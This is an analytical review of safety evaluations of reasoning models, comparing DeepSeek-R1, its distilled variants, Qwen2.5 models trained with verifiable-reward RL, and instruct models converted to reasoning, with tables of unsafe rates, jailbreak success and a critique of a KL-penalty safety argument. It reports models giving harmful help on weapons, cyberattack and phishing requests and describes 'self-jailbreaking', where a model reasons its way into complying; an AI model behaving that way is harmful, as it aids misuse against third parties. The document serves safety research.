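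The filter first compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the response. R1's filtered results therefore depend partly on a chat model's safety training, and they include many more rejections. The unfiltered results are the right ones for comparing training methods because they measure the model itself, which is what anyone gets by running the downloaded weights without a similar filter.

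DeepSeek also reports results on six public benchmarks, where R1 averaged 95.0% safe and V3 96.3%. These averages include the filter on HarmBench. Without it, R1's HarmBench score drops from 89.3% to 35.0% and V3's from 96.0% to 67.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

The safety gap between V3 and R1 nearly disappeared when DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 other languages. Without the filter, V3 scored 75.3% and R1 74.2%, with full marks for a safe response, four-fifths for a rejection and none for an unsafe response. On the same scale, the Chinese and English results are about 81% for V3 and 74% for R1. V3's advantage therefore seems to lie largely in the two languages that dominate DeepSeek's training data.

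### R1 against DeepSeek-V3

Two outside groups also compared R1 with V3. Marjanović and colleagues gave both models 200 HarmBench requests and used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. Zhou and colleagues ran a wider set of tests with GPT-4o as the judge. Subtracting their safety rates from 100% converts them to unsafe rates, like the other figures.

| Test | Source | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe |
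|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 direct questions | *DeepSeek-R1* | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| 200 HarmBench requests | Marjanović and colleagues | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| AIR-Bench: 5,694 prompts drawn from regulations and company policies | Zhou and colleagues | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| MITRE: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | Zhou and colleagues | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of code-running tools, 500 prompts | Zhou and colleagues | 17.8% | 50.4% |
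| Jailbreak templates | *DeepSeek-R1* | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by R1 | Marjanović and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | Zhou and colleagues | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1 did worse on six of the eight tests. Copyright can't fully explain R1's weakness on HarmBench, because Marjanović and colleagues' result came from six categories that don't include copyright.

In their test of 200 requests, R1 gave 60 harmful responses and V3 gave 36. Half of that difference came from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the reported percentages imply that R1 responded harmfully to 13 of the 28 and V3 to one. In cybercrime and misinformation, V3 already responded harmfully to 35% and 50% of requests, and R1 gave only three more harmful responses in each.

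R1's reasoning RL rewarded correct answers to thousands of chemistry and biology questions, which might have made the model more willing to answer dangerous ones. No one has tested this, and 28 requests are too few to support a confident explanation.

Both results in R1's favor come from Zhou and colleagues. R1 fully answered 96% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 98% for V3, so blanket refusal does not explain its better AIR-Bench score. AIR-Bench covers 314 risk categories, many of them unrelated to weapons or hacking, and R1 may handle policy questions better while being more willing to help with technical tasks. The jailbreak results are harder to reconcile. R1 did much worse than V3 under DeepSeek's templates but somewhat better on WildGuard, so the ranking evidently depends on the attack.

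R1 may be more dangerous than V3 even where their unsafe rates are equal, because those rates also don't measure how useful the harmful responses are. On AIR-Bench questions that both models answered unsafely, Zhou and colleagues found that R1's responses scored higher on two reward models trained to measure helpfulness. In 200 simulated phishing conversations, both models attempted the attack every time, but a grader rated R1's social-engineering skill at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17.

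These are comparisons of end level. Marjanović and colleagues call V3 the "base counterpart" of R1, but V3 is a chat model, and R1 did not descend from it. The two are siblings that received different training from V3-Base. R1's higher unsafe rates show that DeepSeek's reasoning recipe produced a less safe model than its chat recipe did, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- R1 may have had less safety training. Marjanović and colleagues favor this explanation.
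- The first 1,300 steps of the final RL stage may have weakened refusals that R1 had learned from V3's SFT data.
- R1 may simply be better at producing a complete answer, which a judge is more likely to mark as harmful help.

DeepSeek could separate the first two by measuring the unsafe rate at three checkpoints: Dev3, step 1,300, and the finished R1. A rise between Dev3 and step 1,300 would point to damage from reasoning RL. A fall over the last 400 steps would show how much the general data and preference rewards helped. If the rate was already high in Dev3 and changed little afterwards, the SFT data would be the likelier cause.

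This evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have done better to start from V3, because DeepSeek's paper includes no reasoning model trained from V3 with the same RL and final safety stage.

### Where the distilled models began

DeepSeek also released six smaller models under the R1 name. It made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models for two or three epochs on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, and did not apply RL to them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists each one's starting checkpoint.

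| Distilled model | Starting checkpoint | Type |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct model |

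Of the six distilled models, only the 70B model, which started from a Llama instruct model, had safety training that it could lose. This difference is easy to miss because DeepSeek's table lists all six starting checkpoints under the heading "Base Model".

For the other five, a comparison with the instruct model of the same family and size can be badly misleading. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, was trained from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. On the 200 direct requests that Peng and colleagues used, that base model failed to refuse 52.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 4%. If the distilled model failed to refuse 30%, it would appear to have lost 26 percentage points of safety when compared with the instruct model, even though it had improved on its actual starting point by 22.5 points.

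R1-Distill-Qwen-7B starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, so it differs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in what it learned before any chat or reasoning training. A gap between the two could come from the pretraining, the distillation, or safety training that only the instruct model received.

A sibling comparison is still useful for deciding which model to deploy, since that decision depends on how the finished models behave, but it doesn't show that reasoning training removed anything.

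DeepSeek also ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model it used for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Testing both resulting models for safety would have given a more informative comparison of RL and distillation, because both started from the same weights, but DeepSeek compared them only on reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues were able to compare the distilled 70B model directly with its parent, Llama 3.3. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% for Llama 3.3 to 46.0% for the distilled model on AIR-Bench, from 27.1% to 22.3% on MITRE, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on misuse of code-running tools. Attacks that insert malicious instructions into a prompt succeeded 39.0% of the time, up from 25.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test, but their WildGuard results show an improvement, with jailbreak success falling from 82.1% to 74.6%. DeepSeek trained the distilled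 model entirely by SFT, so the losses show the effect of fine-tuning an instruct model on R1's data, but not what RL would have done.

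## Qwen2.5: verifiable-reward training on base and instruct checkpoints

DeepSeek published no safety scores for the checkpoints where its reasoning RL began. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon, reports these scores for both base and instruct checkpoints of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They measured harmful responses before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and concluded that RLVR maintains a model's safety guardrails.

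That conclusion comes from pooling all the models. Taken separately, the instruct-started models became slightly more harmful during RLVR but still finished far safer than the base-started ones. The pooled average hides this because one very harmful base model improved greatly.

### How the study worked

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with their starting checkpoints. Two came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which used GRPO on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. One started from Qwen2.5-7B and the other from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. A third model, CodeR1, learned from coding problems.

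The team trained the other three on mathematics. They used GRPO on the 7B and 32B instruct models and REINFORCE++, another RL algorithm, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For comparison, they tested two models that other groups had made by applying SFT on written reasoning to the 32B instruct model.

Each model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. The largest, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts on a broad range of harms. The others cover hate speech (178), physical safety (100), general harmful questions (100) and controversial topics (40). The HarmBench judge marked each response as harmful or not, which gives an unsafe rate. The DeBERTa judge scored each response from 0 to 4.

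All the models received the same plain template, which labeled the user and the assistant and started the answer with "Let's think step by step". This keeps the comparison of retention fair, but the instruct models' unsafe rates could be different in their usual chat format. Removing the "step by step" opening changed the 32B RLVR model's harmfulness scores.

### Results by starting point

The table gives HarmBench unsafe rates before and after RLVR. The I-BeaverTails figures are from the paper. The last two columns are new calculations that weight the five published rates by the number of prompts in each set. The changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

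| Starting checkpoint | RLVR training | I-BeaverTails | All 1,418 prompts | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1% → 28.2% | 26.0% → 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6% → 38.0% | 59.8% → 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | 14.5% → 15.2% | +0.6 |
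| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | 14.5% → 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | 9.8% → 13.8% | +4.0 |

The base-started models look better on retention, since their unsafe rate fell by an average of 8.8 points while the rate for the instruct-started models rose by 2.3. But the instruct-started models all finished with lower unsafe rates. The most harmful of them ended at 16.9%, compared with 28.6% for the least harmful base-started model.

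Among the models trained from instruct checkpoints, the 32B model had the largest rise in unsafe rate. Its rate on I-BeaverTails went up by more than half, and this 5.8-point rise is unlikely to be chance, given standard errors of 0.9 and 1.2 points. Nearly all of the model's overall rise came from that set. Its unsafe rate for hate speech didn't change, and its rate for physical safety fell from 16% to 14%. The 7B model's rise after mathematics training, from 14.3% to 17.1%, could be noise.

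CodeR1 is weaker evidence about retention than the table suggests. Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *Code-R1* that they trained it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. Cho and colleagues paired it with a different release, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 14.9% is still valid as the level after RL, but the 0.6-point change reflects both the effect of RL and any difference between the two releases.

Kini and colleagues report contrary findings on whether converted instruct models keep their safety, so these small rises may not be typical.

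### Why the pooled result shows no degradation

Cho and colleagues report that RLVR lowered the unsafe rate by an average of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). A plain average of the six changes in the table gives a drop of 3.3 points. Without the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that average becomes a rise of 2.4 points. The finding that RLVR did no damage on average therefore depends on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was harmful to begin with and had a lot of room to improve.

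The statistical test has the same weakness. It checked whether harmfulness had increased across all the pairs taken together, and gave a p-value of 1.000. A large fall in two pairs and small rises in four others would produce that value, so it isn't evidence that no individual model got worse.

It is also unclear how much the mathematics model improved. On I-BeaverTails, GRPO cut its HarmBench rate by 10 points and REINFORCE++ cut it by nearly 25. Its DeBERTa score only fell from 2.90 to 2.86 with GRPO and 2.76 with REINFORCE++, on a scale where 4 is the most harmful. The two measures may differ because HarmBench's instructions exclude vague or very short responses. A model that still goes along with harmful requests but gives less usable answers would then score better with HarmBench and about the same with DeBERTa.

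Lost ability is a plausible reason for the REINFORCE++ model's lower unsafe rate. That model scored 57.8% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its GSM8K score hardly changed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety results should be read alongside capability, and this result is a good example of why. Lost ability can't explain the GRPO model's lower unsafe rate, because that model's MATH-500 score rose to 80.2%.

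The paper is also inconsistent about which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. Its list of models and its discussion of algorithms both give Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its table of reasoning scores places the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is probably correct, because the pooled figure of −3.2 only works out with that starting model. If the run had started from the instruct model, it would show a rise from 14.5% to 39.4%, by far the worst loss of safety under RLVR in the study.

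The high unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B matters beyond this study because DeepSeek used the same checkpoint to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Before any distillation, the checkpoint's unsafe rate on I-BeaverTails was already 48 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a comparison between the distilled model and the instruct model would include that initial gap.

### Two 7B models with similar reasoning skill

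The best comparison of end levels is between models that reason about equally well, and two of the 7B models come close.

| | Base start | Instruct start |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% → 91.7% | 91.4% → 90.4% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% → 78.2% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3% → 15.6% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Unsafe, all 1,418 prompts | 26.0% → 28.6% | 14.5% → 16.9% |

Mathematics training closed the reasoning gap between the two models, which finished within two points of each other on all three mathematics tests. Their unsafe rates rose by similar amounts, so the safety gap barely changed, and the model trained from the base checkpoint still gave harmful help about 1.7 times as often as the one trained from the instruct checkpoint.

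Both models are the same size, come from the same family and were trained with GRPO, so comparing them is closer to a fair experiment than anything in DeepSeek's results. But the two groups of researchers trained them on different problems. The instruct model's earlier training also covered far more than safety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal data. Neither model received safety training afterwards, so we don't know how much of the gap such training could close, or how much of it that would take.

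Starting from an instruct model could weaken reasoning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a 24B Mistral base model averaged 49.6% on six mathematics tests after RL, but only 34.4% when it received 1,000 steps of general SFT before RL. The Qwen pair shows no such drop. However, RL did little for the Qwen instruct model, which gained two problems out of 30 on AIME and lost a point on each of the other tests.

The Qwen2.5 base models may also be unusual. Their pretraining included a lot of synthetic data, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that they could already follow instructions. A base model trained on less synthetic data might differ from Qwen2.5 in its unsafe rate both before and after reinforcement learning.

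### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Cho and colleagues found much larger losses in the two SFT models. All three models in the lower rows of this table started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Model | Unsafe, I-BeaverTails | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B (SFT) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
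| s1.1-32B (SFT) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The s1.1 model gave harmful help on half of the prompts, five times as often as its parent, even though it was trained on reasoning rather than harmful material. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes one way this can happen. After harmless training on mathematics or code, a model may reason its way into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse, for instance by assuming that the user has a legitimate purpose.

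Cho and colleagues infer from this contrast that the verifiable reward is what protects safety. A simpler explanation may be that RLVR changed the model less overall. The SFT models learned to solve 16 and 18 of the 30 AIME problems, whereas the RLVR model went from four to five. Since its behavior on mathematics hardly changed, it isn't surprising that its behavior on harmful requests also changed less than theirs. A better test would compare RLVR and SFT models that started from the same model and gained the same amount of reasoning skill.

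The loss of safety from SFT also varies. OpenThinker reasons slightly better than s1.1, but its unsafe rate is a little over half that of s1.1, so the choice of training examples evidently matters a great deal.

### The theory of why RLVR might preserve safety

Cho and colleagues support their measurements with a mathematical argument. They assume that each response follows one of a finite number of paths. For a given prompt, path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The starting model takes path r with probability p_ref(r).

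RL with a KL penalty looks for a new distribution over paths, q, that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

F(q) = Σ q(r) g(r) − β Σ q(r) log[q(r) / p_ref(r)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, weighted by β. We can find the best q in four steps.

1. Define a candidate, p\*(r) = p_ref(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
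2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get g(r) = β log[p\*(r) / p_ref(r)] + β log Z.
3. Put this expression for g(r) into F(q). The p_ref terms cancel, leaving F(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p\*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. F(q) is therefore largest when q = p\*.

So the ideal result of training is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(g(r)/β) and then rescaled. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s.

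*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) helps interpret this by treating the starting model as a prior belief about how to respond, the reward as evidence, and the trained model as the updated belief. In this view, where the reward has no bearing on a question, the trained model keeps the starting model's behavior, including any harmful behavior.

The next part of the argument works out how far average safety can move. Write w(r) for the multiplier exp(g(r)/β), and E_ref for an average over the starting model's responses. Average safety after training is then

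E\*[s] = E_ref[s·w] / E_ref[w]

By the definition of covariance, E_ref[s·w] equals E_ref[s]·E_ref[w] + Cov_ref(s, w). Substituting this and subtracting the original average gives the drift:

E\*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

The paper presents the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound on the drift, but its proof shows that the two are equal. Training makes the model safer if safe responses tend to earn more reward than unsafe ones, which makes the covariance positive, and less safe if unsafe responses tend to earn more. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and average safety does not change, which is how the paper explains its results.

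### An example with two responses

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request only by helping or refusing, and that a base model helps 40% of the time and an instruct model 5%. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of helping by exp(d/β), where d is the reward for helping minus the reward for refusing.

| d | β | Odds multiplied by | Base start, 40% | Instruct start, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
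| 0 | any | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 64.4% | 12.5% |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 19.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰ | about 100% | about 100% |

The covariance formula gives the same answers. For the base model in the second row, when refusing earns 0 and harmful help earns 0.1, the multipliers are 1 and 2.72, so E_ref[w] is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.69. Only refusals count as safe, so E_ref[s] and E_ref[s·w] are both 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1.69 = −0.41, and dividing by 1.69 gives a drift of −0.24. Safety falls from 60% to about 36%, which matches the unsafe rate of 64.4%.

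In the first row, the theory's condition holds exactly and both models preserve their safety perfectly, but one still gives harmful help on 40% of requests. "Preserved" means only that safety is unchanged from the starting model, so even a flawless proof would give no reason to think that a model trained from a base checkpoint is safe.

The second row shows why changes in percentage points can mislead. The odds rose by the same factor for both models, yet the base model's rate rose by 24 points and the instruct model's by only 7.5. Measured by odds, the 32B instruct model deteriorated most in the Qwen results. Its odds of harmful help on I-BeaverTails rose by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.1 for the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

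### What a very small penalty does to the guarantee

The last row of the example is closest to the settings that Cho and colleagues used. Following *SimpleRL-Zoo*, they set β to 0.001 for the 32B model and 0.0001 for the 7B models. At 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. If that difference favored harmful help, either model would end up giving it practically every time, and the starting point would make no difference. If it favored refusing, both would refuse practically every time.

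With a β this small, the theory predicts little drift only if safety and reward are almost perfectly independent. The 32B model's odds rose by a factor of 1.7, which at β = 0.001 corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.0005. The theory fits the small change the team measured, but it would have fit a total loss of refusals equally well.

When independence fails, the paper's worst-case limit on the drift is the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average of (p\*(r)/p_ref(r) − 1)² over the starting model's responses. Safety ranges from 0 to 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. In the last row of the example, it is 1.22 for the base start and 4.36 for the instruct start, so it rules out no amount of drift in either case. The limit is looser for the instruct model because harmful responses were rarer there and their probability had further to rise.

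The measured models probably never came near this optimum. The team used early stopping, and a short run of small updates can leave a model close to its starting point whatever the value of β. In that case, the models kept refusing mainly because training was limited, and the formula for p\* explains little of the result. A developer who trained for thousands of steps couldn't rely on the same result.

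Cho and colleagues argue that GRPO and REINFORCE++ should have nearly the same effect on safety because both aim at p\*, and they cite the similar DeBERTa scores as evidence. But on HarmBench, the same starting model reached 52.6% with GRPO and 38.0% with REINFORCE++, a large difference for two methods with the same target.

GRPO may not converge to p\*. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out the policy that it does converge to. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and uses its own form of the KL penalty, it adjusts the reference model's probabilities by a function other than the exponential. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that each round of GRPO depends on the previous round's success rate as well as on the reference model.

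Vojnovic and Yun also note that at a common default of β = 0.04, the reward may already dominate the reference model's preferences. The Qwen runs used β values 40 and 400 times smaller. One part of the theory still holds under GRPO, which also learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward.

### Harmful requests are absent from the training data

Cho and colleagues suggest that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. This describes a training run that includes harmful requests, whereas the actual runs contained only mathematics or code. If harmful requests were included, every response to them would earn zero because they have no correct mathematical answer, so the covariance would also be zero.

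The difference matters because neither the reward nor the KL penalty directly constrains replies to prompts outside the training data. The proof finds the best distribution for each training prompt separately and does not cover other prompts.

The result holds for the prompts that appear in training, but it is nearly trivial there. Almost every response to a mathematics problem is safe, so s(r) hardly varies and its covariance with anything is close to zero. Extending the result to harmful requests requires assuming that training on mathematics problems does not change how the model responds to those requests.

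Reinforcement learning on mathematics can substantially change a model's responses to prompts unlike any it trained on, because the same weights produce every response. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, training Qwen2.5-32B on about 8,000 mathematics problems raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.7% to 82.5%, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 24.6% to 31.2%. These changes happened to be improvements, and some may only reflect better formatting of answers.

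*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that reasoning and safety are connected inside the 3B and 7B instruct versions of Qwen2.5. It identifies one direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect reasoning and another that separates refusing from complying, much like the refusal directions in base models. In the middle and later layers, the two directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13. Moving a model towards better reasoning would therefore tend to move it slightly away from refusing.

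Both models then underwent SFT on 10,000 examples of harmless written reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the 7B model fulfilled rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. A simple classifier could still use the trained model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, so the model had kept the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often.

This counts against assuming independence, though not decisively. The connection is weak, and most of the change in activations during training was unrelated to the safety direction. Similar damage did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or in similar-sized instruct models from Google and Mistral. The experiments also used SFT, and no one has repeated them with RLVR.

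### Learning from the model's own answers

The training data may explain the results better than the KL penalty does. RL trains a model on its own answers (on-policy data), whereas SFT examples may be very unlike anything the model would have written.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared GRPO and SFT on four Llama and Qwen2.5 instruct models. They trained each model on one task and then measured its losses on others, including two sets of safety prompts. GRPO improved the target task without noticeable losses elsewhere, while SFT caused larger losses. Removing GRPO's KL penalty (β = 0) made little difference in most cases, so the penalty does not explain why the models kept their other skills.

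They illustrate the mechanism with a simple simulation in which a model's behavior has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside data shifted probability from the old-knowledge peak to the new task. Training on the model's own samples moved the new-task peak and left the old-knowledge peak nearly intact. If an instruct model's refusals form a peak far from its mathematics, RLVR could improve the mathematics and leave the refusals largely unchanged.

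Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion after training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with no KL penalty. Among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tended to find one close to the original model. Models with a larger KL divergence from the original on the new task forgot more, and this relationship accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments.

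Forgetting depended more on how far training moved the model from the original than on the algorithm. In a small image-recognition experiment, SFT on answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than RL. This is consistent with the large losses in s1.1 and OpenThinker, which were trained to imitate reasoning that their parent model would rarely have written.

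Like the KL theory, this account predicts that a model stays near its starting point, so it gives no reason to prefer starting from a base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave harmful responses to about half of the prompts after GRPO. There is also less evidence on refusals than on forgetting in general. Chen and colleagues average the results from their two safety sets with those from the other tasks, and none of the six language benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used measures compliance with harmful requests.

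## Instruct models converted into reasoning models: what safety survives

When developers use RL to turn an instruct model into a reasoning model, the model seems to keep most of its refusals of direct harmful requests. SFT on written reasoning can remove far more of these refusals. There is less evidence about whether the model keeps its low toxicity and resistance to bias. Its safety can also weaken sharply when it works in a new format, such as searching the web before it answers.

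Most of the reasoning models in the broadest study of these conversions did not start from the instruct models they are compared with. This choice of baselines explains much of the study's apparent conflict with the Qwen2.5 results, in which RLVR did little damage to instruct models.

### An audit across six dimensions

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared instruct models with reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They sorted the reasoning models into three routes: SFT on written reasoning, RL with GRPO or a similar algorithm, and distillation from a stronger model. They scored only the final answers, on six dimensions:

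- safety, meaning refusal of harmful requests from a dataset called HADES
- toxicity, measured by having the model continue 1,200 toxic openings and scoring the text with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer
- stereotyping, measured by the share of responses that a judge model finds discriminatory
- machine ethics, meaning verdicts on whether everyday actions are wrong
- robustness, meaning correct answers to news questions and abstention when the events are too recent for the model to know
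- privacy, meaning protection of personal details that appear earlier in the prompt

The table shows each route's average, in percent. The GRPO privacy figure is a new average of the published scores for the three GRPO models.

| Measure | Instruct | SFT | GRPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, prompt that forbids it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
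| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals to give a moral verdict | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Abstentions on news too recent to know | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Personal details leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

After GRPO, toxicity under neutral prompts rose from 17.7% to 31.4% and stereotyping from 4.9% to 14.4%, the largest rise of the three routes. SFT did worst on most other measures. Kini and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does not preserve alignment by default.

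The audit's most striking figure, a fall in safety from 80% to 20%, comes entirely from distilled models. The audit did not include a safety test of the GRPO models, so it has no result for how RL affects refusals of harmful requests. The chart that contains this figure also mixes training routes, using distillation for safety, GRPO for stereotyping and SFT for the other four dimensions, so no single route produced all the losses it shows.

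### Which models began from their baselines

DeepSeek made all four of the audit's distilled models from base checkpoints, so the difference between 80% and 20% compares models trained from the same base and doesn't measure how much safety an instruct model loses when it is converted into a reasoning model.

The GRPO group has the same problem. The audit pairs DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made from a mathematics base model. The audit also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so we can compare DeepScaleR with its actual starting model.

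| Measure | Audit's baseline: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Actual parent: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | After RL: DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 11.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Toxicity, prompt that forbids it | 10.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| Refusals to give a moral verdict | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
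| Details leaked after three examples of refusing | 42.2% | 4.6% | 6.4% |

DeepScaleR looks much more toxic and biased than the instruct model, but nearly all of the apparent increase was already present in the distilled model it was trained from. RL greatly improved its mathematics but changed its toxicity and bias little.

DeepScaleR also accounts for almost all of the GRPO result on stereotyping. It scored 43.0% under neutral prompts, while the other two models in that average scored 0.2% and 0.0%. The rise in refusals to give a moral verdict also comes almost entirely from DeepScaleR, since the other two models in that average refused less than 1% of the time.

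To rule out mathematics training as the cause, Kini and colleagues added a coding model, DeepCoder-1.5B, and found a similar toxicity score of 23.9%. They infer that GRPO-style training itself raises toxicity. But DeepCoder started from the same distilled model as DeepScaleR, according to Agentica's model card for *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*. That parent model scored 23.3%, so the two would be expected to score about the same even if RL had no effect.

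The starting points of the other GRPO models are less clear. DeepCoder-14B's stereotyping scores are close to those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which suggests a similar origin. The audit pairs two Qwen3-4B reasoning models with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 but doesn't show that either was trained from it. One of them, the original Qwen3-4B, can't have been, because it came out months before that instruct model.

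These two Qwen3 models had the largest rises in toxicity under neutral prompts in the GRPO group, from 8.6% to about 35%. If the newer one started from the instruct model, its rise would be a serious loss of safety. Without confirmation of that, the result shows only that the finished reasoning models are more toxic than a chat model of the same family and size.

### What the SFT models lost

In the audit, only the s1.1 models were clearly trained from the baselines they are compared with. Their developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruct models on about 1,000 examples of written reasoning in science, mathematics and puzzles.

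| Measure | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 11.9% → 40.4% | 32.6% → 41.2% | 27.4% → 44.3% |
| Toxicity, prompt that forbids it | 10.5% → 41.3% | 27.6% → 40.5% | 18.0% → 40.9% |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 16.0% → 15.6% | 2.0% → 0.5% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| Details leaked after three examples of refusing | 42.2% → 88.0% | 9.9% → 84.7% | 42.7% → 75.5% |

Before SFT, instructing the 14B model not to produce toxic text lowered its toxicity score by about nine points. After SFT, the same instruction lowered the score by about three points, and it made no useful difference to the two smaller models. Including three examples of refusals in the prompt also no longer did much to stop the models from revealing personal details. Stereotyping under neutral prompts hardly changed, so SFT did not damage every kind of safety equally.

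Some of the measured losses may be formatting problems. The 1.5B model "refused" every short moral question when the prompt had no examples but none when it included five worked examples, probably because without them it failed to give its verdict in the required form. Exact-match accuracy on the 2023 news questions also fell to zero for all three models. If we also count responses that contain the correct answer within longer text, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 9.0% before SFT and 9.7% after. The larger models still got worse by this measure, falling from 14.7% to 6.2% and from 19.6% to 9.9%.

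The 1.5B model also lost some reasoning ability, falling from 49.8% to 42.4% on MATH-500. Its conversion into a reasoning model therefore failed, and the 7B and 14B results are better evidence of how conversion affects safety.

### What the drift measurement can show

Kini and colleagues suggest that these losses come from behavioral drift, a broad change in the responses a model tends to give. They measured drift with the KL divergence between the reasoning model and the instruct model. To estimate it, they sampled responses from the reasoning model and averaged the difference in log-probability under the two models over many prompts. All measurements used models with 1.5 billion parameters.

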